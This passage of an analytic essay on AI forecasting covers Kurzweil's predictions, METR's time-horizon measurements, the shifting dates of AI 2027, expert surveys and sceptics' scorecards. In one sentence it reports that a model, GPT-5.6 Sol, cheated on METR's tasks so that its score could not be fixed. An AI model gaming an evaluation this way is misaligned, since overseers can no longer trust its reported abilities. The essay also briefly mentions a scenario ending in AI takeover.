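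Kurzweil could have prevented most of this argument by making a more specific prediction. If he had predicted, for instance, that a fifth of American adults would use spoken translation at least once a month by the end of 2009, he would plainly have been wrong.

### Successes and failures by subject

Kurzweil's most accurate predictions were about software and networks. He correctly predicted that most phone calls would be wireless and that people would download books, music and films to portable devices. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Speech recognition and machine translation improved as he predicted, but later than he expected. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noted that some of his predictions about them had come true only in the previous few years, and doubted that anyone could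 have foreseen this in 1999 by extrapolating from the progress of the methods then in use.

Kurzweil's least accurate predictions depended on new physical devices or large changes in the human body. He expected virtual reality in glasses and contact lenses to become the main way to communicate, and three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to become the main material for computing. He also expected life expectancy to exceed 100 years by 2019, when it was about 79 in the United States.

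Kurzweil expected an ordinary computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars to perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second in 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with a version of Apple's iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and could perform about 11 trillion calculations a second. By that measure, the prediction was about 1,800 times too high, although graphics chips could do simpler arithmetic much faster.

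### Right but ten years early?

Kurzweil's defenders sometimes say that he describes the future correctly but expects it about ten years too soon. If so, most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029, and many should have already. The table shows how ten of them stood in December 2026. These ten cover several subjects but are not a random sample, so the total is only a rough guide.

| Prediction for 2019 | True in 2019? | True in December 2026? |
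|---|---|---|
| People routinely use translation software in conversation | Partly | Yes |
| Some people have deep relationships with automated personalities | Rarely | Yes |
| Virtual artists emerge in all the arts | Barely | Yes |
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms are in wide use | Partly | Neural networks are; genetic algorithms are much less common |
| People speak and gesture to computers instead of using keyboards | No | No, though many people talk to AI systems |
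| Convincing artificial touch is widely available | No | No |
| Computers do most of the driving | No | No, though driverless taxis operate in some cities |
| A $4,000 computer matches the brain | No | No, by a factor of about 14 |
| Nanotube lattices are the main computing material | No | No |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | No | No |

The factor of 14 is based on the price of AI chips in late 2025 and an inflation-adjusted budget of about $7,800. If price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, the gap will close in about 2032, 13 years later than Kurzweil predicted.

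The defence works fairly well for software. Language models made three of the predictions true, or much more clearly true, within seven years of the deadline. It fails for artificial touch, nanotubes and lifespan, since nothing suggests that any of these will match his predictions by 2029. Some predictions for 2009 are also still false 17 years later, including the claim that people would dictate most text.

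In 2001, Kurzweil expected medicine to reach longevity escape velocity within ten years. In 2026, he gave the date as 2032. His predicted date moved 21 years later over those 25 years, so the wait shrank only from ten years to six.

A few predictions came true for reasons that had little to do with accelerating technology. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. This happened in many countries a few months later because of the covid-19 pandemic, but most schools went back to teaching in person when they reopened. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person.

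Another possibility is that everything takes about twice as long as Kurzweil expects, in which case the 2019 predictions should mostly come true by 2039. A fixed delay of ten years would move human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 and the singularity from 2045 to 2055. If events instead take twice as long, counting from the book that introduced each date, human-level AI would arrive in 2059 and the singularity in 2085. The results so far fit neither rule, because the delay depends so much on the kind of technology.

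### What the record says about 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil gave his predictions without probabilities, so nobody can measure how well his confidence matched his results (his calibration). Someone who had given each of the 2019 predictions a 25 per cent chance would have been well calibrated, but Kurzweil wrote as though he expected nearly all of them to come true. He also had little reason to change his method, because he counted only three clear failures among his predictions for 2009.

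Kurzweil's record is weak evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2029, as he predicted. Human-level AI depends mostly on software, the subject on which he did best, but the software he predicted often came late. As of December 2026, AI systems are already close to expert level in some fields, and their strengths and failures are much better evidence about the next three years than the accuracy of his 1999 book.

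How Kurzweil scores his predictions may matter more when the 2029 deadline arrives. In 2010 he described a film he was making in which an AI character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that he would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor in that case, but argued that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". That is reasonable, since four years is a small error for a forecast made three decades ahead, but a government or company that had planned for 2029 would have prepared four years too early.

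Kurzweil's record casts more doubt on his 2045 date for the singularity. That date depends on robots small enough to enter the brain, and he most overestimated progress in tiny machines and major changes to the body. As of 2026, the predicted date is 19 years away, nearly as far off as 2019 was when he published his predictions for that year.

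## Why it is hard to date a transformation a few years ahead

Kurzweil made most of his predictions at least ten years ahead, while by late 2026 some forecasters expected machines to take over AI research within about a year. Most of these newer forecasts use the same method as Kurzweil's. The forecaster measures a trend, chooses a threshold at which the transformation begins, and calculates when the trend will cross it. Even if the trend is real and the threshold seems close, the date can be wrong by years.

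### How errors move the date

Let x₀ be the current value of some measure of AI ability, X the threshold and T the doubling time. If growth is exponential, the wait is

T × log₂(X/x₀)

Suppose AI agents can now handle tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a forecaster thinks they could replace human AI researchers once they can handle tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times the current length, or about seven doublings. If the length doubles every four months, agents will reach the threshold in about 28 months.

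If the right threshold is k times higher than assumed, the transformation comes log₂ k doubling times later. A threshold ten times too low makes the forecast 13 months too early, and one a hundred times too low makes it 27 months too early. The error is the same however far away the threshold is, so 13 months would hardly matter in a forecast for 2045, but here it is almost half the wait. Overestimating the current value by the same factor has the same effect.

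An error in the estimated doubling time matters more when more doublings remain. If a forecast assumes that ability doubles every four months but it actually takes six, the predicted date will be two months too early with one doubling left and 14 months too early with seven left. Over the 30 doublings in Kurzweil's calculation for 2045, the same error would make the date five years too early. More data can reduce this error, but they help much less in estimating the threshold, because nobody has yet seen a machine cross it.

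### METR's time horizon

Short-term forecasts often rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the time a human expert takes, which METR measures for most tasks by paying experienced professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of the successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

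A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The agent's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The table's estimates come from METR (2026), except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column shows each confidence interval in doublings.

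| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 |

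At four months per doubling, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months of progress. Lee quotes David Rein of METR warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy". The test had few tasks left that the best models could not do. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours and warned that any measurement above that was unreliable. The following month, METR could not produce a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its time horizon under three scoring rules: 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest.

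The doubling time also depends on the period measured. METR calculated 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Changing the set of tasks had cut the last figure from 109 days to 89. The next table shows how many months it would take at each rate to get from 16 hours to each of four thresholds.

| Threshold | Doublings | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
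| A working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 30 | 44 | 66 |

Nobody knows which row matters for automating research, so a forecaster can defend almost any estimate of the wait from four months to five and a half years.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth.

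Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that could affect the trend too. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 required much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was. But this cannot explain the rise from one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every 3.3 months, because all of that rise was above the easier range.

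### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks seldom involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and that the estimates of how long people take to do them come from a small and biased sample. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of current AI. METR acknowledges much of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire who does not know the project, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

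AI has also improved quickly at real work, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

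Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, though from a much lower starting level. The 80 per cent horizon barely rose, from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data.

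Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also found a large gap at 80 per cent success, where extrapolations of METR's chart gave horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam discusses the objections that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each took four months, real work would lag behind the tests by 20 months. But if the 80 per cent horizon kept growing as slowly as those rough curves suggest, closing the gap would take about eight years. The figures are too few to support that forecast, but they show how much a forecast can depend on the success rate chosen.

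Judgement is another weak point for AI models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The same month, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

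### The changing dates of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted that AI agents would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". In the scenario, a fictional company automates coding, then uses the automated coders to automate AI research, and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. The scenario has one ending in which the AI kills everyone and another in which people slow down and keep control.

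Even then, 2027 was earlier than the team's central estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event as likely as not, had slipped to 2028 while the team was writing. Other members expected it even later.

One part of the forecast extended METR's trend until AI could do all of a company's coding. Another estimated how much these automated coders would speed up research. The authors gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, and this assumption drew the most important criticism. As a physicist who writes under the name titotal pointed out in June 2025, such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes T, all the doublings together take

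T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at one minute or one hour, so the final date does not depend on how capable AI is today.

The argument for expecting growth to speed up is that people can carry out projects of almost any length, so a machine that matched them in every way would have an infinite horizon. But this does not explain why each doubling should be 10 per cent shorter than the last. If each were 2 per cent shorter, the horizon would become infinite after 50T instead of 10T. METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola.

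The project has since changed its dates several times, and also the milestones it dates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI better than people at everything | End of 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
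| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human researchers | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo said the delay announced in December was because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had lowered the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one, and his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In a plain extrapolation from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, the lower threshold brings the date forward by nine months and the faster doubling by another 13. The project's model is more complicated, but the total is close to the change it announced.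 The part of the change due to the lower threshold reflects a revised judgement about what automation requires, not faster progress.

By August, the project preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI then made programmers twice as fast, that the threshold was twenty times normal speed, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. That gain had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But people disagreed about the starting point. A METR experiment had found a speed-up of as little as 1.04 times, which METR itself thought too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. From those starting points, reaching the threshold would take 44 and 13 months respectively.

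The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which put progress five months ahead of the original scenario. In August they had judged progress to be 10 to 30 per cent slower than in the scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

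They were right to take such a large surprise seriously, but it is also a reason to distrust the model. One of their new estimates keeps the old model and discards every simulation that does not match the 1.7-fold figure. This leaves only runs that were very unlikely under the model, and their median date for a machine researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

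The evidence behind the change is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data. At the bottom of METR's plausible range, AI would provide a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a machine researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warned that small changes in acceleration can greatly shift a predicted date.

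Forecasters can also be too cautious. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra of METR made predictions about AI for the whole of 2026. Within weeks, her software engineering predictions seemed much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

The project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in mid-2026. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction, so the date in its title does not mean the forecast has moved back 13 years. *Plan A* proposes an international agreement to postpone superintelligence until 2040. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a temporary pause in the most advanced research, agreed between the United States and China, with measures to catch cheating. Semafor's reviewer thought existing AI could support years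 of economic growth in the meantime, but found the political cooperation hard to believe.

### Altman's predictions for 2026 and 2027

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

Altman's prediction for 2026 came true. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*, and AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier. On a loose reading, though, the prediction was true before Altman made it. In May 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain small matrices with fewer multiplications than any known method. Altman set no threshold, but the 2026 results would have met almost any he could have chosen.

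The prediction about robots is still open, and its wording makes it hard to score. Factory robots have done tasks in the real world since the 1960s, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities. If Altman meant a robot that can do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home, the prediction sets a demanding test for 2027. But he wrote only that such robots "may" arrive, so the prediction would not be false even if none did.

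### Problems that better data would not solve

Forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened, but they disagree on what counts as similar to human-level AI. Two changes, agriculture and industry, have transformed the world economy in about 12,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another in any three-year period is about 0.05 per cent. Someone could instead treat human-level AI as a research goal that scientists have pursued without success for 70 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, gives a 4 per cent chance of success in the next three years. A third forecaster might start above 50 per cent because AI largely solved many of the hard tests of 2025 within about a year. Evidence about current systems should change all three estimates, but people who start this far apart can still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

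Definitions also shift as machines improve. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* argues that people have abused the term AGI until it is no longer useful, and proposes asking whether a machine can do a whole job indefinitely without human help. That standard is clearer, but whether a machine meets it depends heavily on the last small part of the work. If AI does 99 per cent of a job, one person can handle a hundred times as much work, and at 99.9 per cent a thousand times as much, but the company still needs that person. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give dates years apart if one means "almost all" of a job and the other means "all" of it.

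Even a forecaster who correctly dated a new ability would not know when it would change most people's lives. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argued after the Mythos Preview result that a record on METR's test would not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Suppose a machine researcher arrives within six months of the predicted date, but other industries take anywhere from two to twenty years to adopt the technology. Dating the invention more precisely would hardly improve the forecast for society, because the uncertainty about adoption is so much larger.

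Forecasts also change what people do. Moore's law gave chip companies a timetable to plan around, which helped make it come true. METR's chart may now have a similar effect. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete for the highest score and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the trend. Other forecasts are meant as warnings, as the 1960 population forecast partly was, and succeed if people prevent what they predict. After predicting a machine researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or slow down.

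The forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development substantially. That is sensible, because their readers might prevent the event, but it will make the forecast hard to judge. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. If no machine researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, the forecasters could say that the slowdown worked, while their critics could say that the trend was never going to reach the threshold. To make the forecast testable, they would need to specify in advance how long a delay, and at how many companies, counts as substantial.

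## What expert surveys, forecasting contests and motives show about forecasts

A small group of people expects a machine researcher in 2027, and few outsiders can check their forecasting models. Outsiders can instead look at what AI researchers in general expect, which forecasters have a good record, and who gains if the public believes a particular date.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes what was then the largest survey of this kind. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals answered questions about when machines would gain various abilities. Their forecasts are now out of date because they predate nearly all the systems in use in 2026, but the survey remains the best evidence of how much the wording of a question can change a forecast.

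In one question, 1,714 people estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were asked to consider when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore roles such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Another 774 people answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116.

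A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants answered the question about tasks and others the one about jobs, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The 69-year gap between their answers must therefore come mainly from the difference between the questions.

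The questions differed in more than one word. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about jobs had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation will probably give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues do not know which difference mattered most, but they also found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

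A smaller change, in how participants stated their forecasts, also had a large effect. Half named the year by which they thought an event had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. On the question about tasks, the first method produced a wait of 17 years and the second a wait of 34. A headline about what AI researchers believed in 2023 could therefore have accurately given the date as 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on how they were asked.

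Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, although the organisers offered payment. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. Grace, in *FAQ*, argues that the low response rate did not distort the results much. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected human-level machines sooner, so including more of them would have made the forecast earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Even a perfect response rate would not solve this if optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

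One of the more specific forecasts has already failed. Participants expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics in the 2040s or later, about 20 years after writing a bestselling novel. AI solved several such problems in 2026.

### The expert panel of 2026

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 the results were still "coming soon". The newest large set of dates predicted by experts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

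The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

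If we include the 20 per cent chance that no such agreement comes this century, the chance of agreement is 20 per cent by 2039 and reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. News reports could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", a date that leaves out the chance of no agreement this century.

The question also asks panellists to forecast how the panel will vote. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the institute for reporting these forecasts as a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress. If 23 per cent of judges will say that a scenario came true, the scenario itself may still be almost certain to fall short. An argument over the definition of AGI could also delay agreement that it exists until years after it is built.

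People who volunteer to forecast AI tend to expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous year's exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reissues an older survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013.

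| Who answered | When | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every job | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project's volunteers | 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 |
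| Expert panel | 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |

The experts' forecast of when machines could do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. That was a reasonable response to a surprise, but it also shows that the experts had not allowed for such a surprise in their earlier forecast.

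### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and the progress of several technologies. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's later paper, scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened. The first is gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The others are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

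| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, though they too thought each result unlikely. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both underestimated the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

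Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but not accurate enough to beat the extended trend. This supports Kurzweil's basic method against expert intuition, at least over two or three years. But the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, and they would not help much if the trend changed abruptly.

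The tournament did not show whose long-range views to trust, either. According to Grace and colleagues, its median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The institute found almost no correlation between views on such risks and accuracy on the short-term questions. One question that is still open asks whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, a deadline close to Kurzweil's. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

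Newer forecasts have also been too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports an August and September 2025 survey on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later. Some of the low answers may have been about when the prize would be awarded, because its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Others came from people who thought that current AI could not do creative mathematics.

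Repeated underestimates are stronger evidence against the experts than one outcome they considered 10 per cent likely, since such outcomes should happen one time in ten. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon on METR's tests to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey had finished.

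Forecasters have not always been too cautious. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups could predict the next year's test scores but disagreed about what would follow from them, and one year's results cannot settle that disagreement.

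### A sceptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and formerly led MIT's AI laboratory, has one of the longest public records among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He predicted that most of the developments would happen "no earlier than" a given year, some by a given year, and a few not in his lifetime.

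Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that he had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had found him very pessimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would make up 30 per cent of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5 per cent. He had also hoped that someone would demonstrate a robot by 2025 that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but he had seen nothing close to it.

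Brooks was most clearly too pessimistic about taxis. He predicted that a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major US city no earlier than 2032. By his own account, Waymo was running a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks does not accept this as a plain miss, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. He is right that the industry had promised cars that would need no such help. But passengers still ride with nobody at the wheel, and a taxi company that had planned for 2032 would have been badly unprepared.

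Kurzweil reads his predictions loosely enough to count late technologies as nearly on time, whereas Brooks reads this prediction so strictly that he does not count an early technology as early. Brooks is more generous about his prediction that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a success, while admitting that he had not foreseen that they would be the next big thing. Yet language models are deep neural networks, as Brooks explains, so they extended deep learning rather than replacing it.

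The form of Brooks's predictions also helps his record, because a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is still correct if it happens late or never. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven predictions ahead of their dates and left 19 open. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" predictions, and he marked them all correct. The seventh predicted that space tourism flights would run more than once a week by 2026, and he marked it too optimistic. His record is good evidence that new machines spread slowly through the physical world, but much weaker evidence about software, where he made few predictions and did not foresee the most important development.

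### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

Brooks also helped to spread the suspicion that forecasters choose such dates in the hope of benefiting themselves. In his book *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he recalled a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a colleague at MIT. Maes had gathered public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn 70. Kevin Kelly later coined the term "Maes–Garreau law" for people's tendency to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just early enough for them to benefit from it. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope among the people he interviewed.

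Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). In a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI going back to 1950, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each prediction to a single year and compared it with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the law were true, many predicted dates should fall shortly before the forecaster's expected death, but they found no such cluster.

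More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. The pattern was the same among experts and non-experts, and among predictions that had already failed.

The habit of predicting that a technology is twenty years away may explain why the Maes–Garreau law seemed so convincing. A 45-year-old who says "in twenty years" picks a date when they will be 65, well within an ordinary lifetime, even if they never thought about death. Older forecasters provide a better test. Under the Maes–Garreau law, a 75-year-old should expect the technology within about ten years, but under the twenty-year habit they would still say twenty. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that two decades is near enough to attract attention and far enough away for several breakthroughs to seem possible. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career,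 which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

Kurzweil's main dates fit neither pattern. He was 50 when he published his defence of 2029, and he has kept that date as the wait has shrunk from thirty years to three. He will be 97 in 2045, well beyond his ordinary life expectancy. His date for longevity escape velocity looks more like wishful thinking, because he would be 84 when it arrived and he has repeatedly moved it later as he has aged.

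The expert surveys resemble the twenty-year habit. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to do every task in 24 years, and the 2026 panel put AGI 24 years away. Different people answered different questions, so this doesn't prove that experts push the date back each year. It would be more worrying if, in 2030, the same panel using the same definition still put AGI 24 years away.

### The singularity as religious hope

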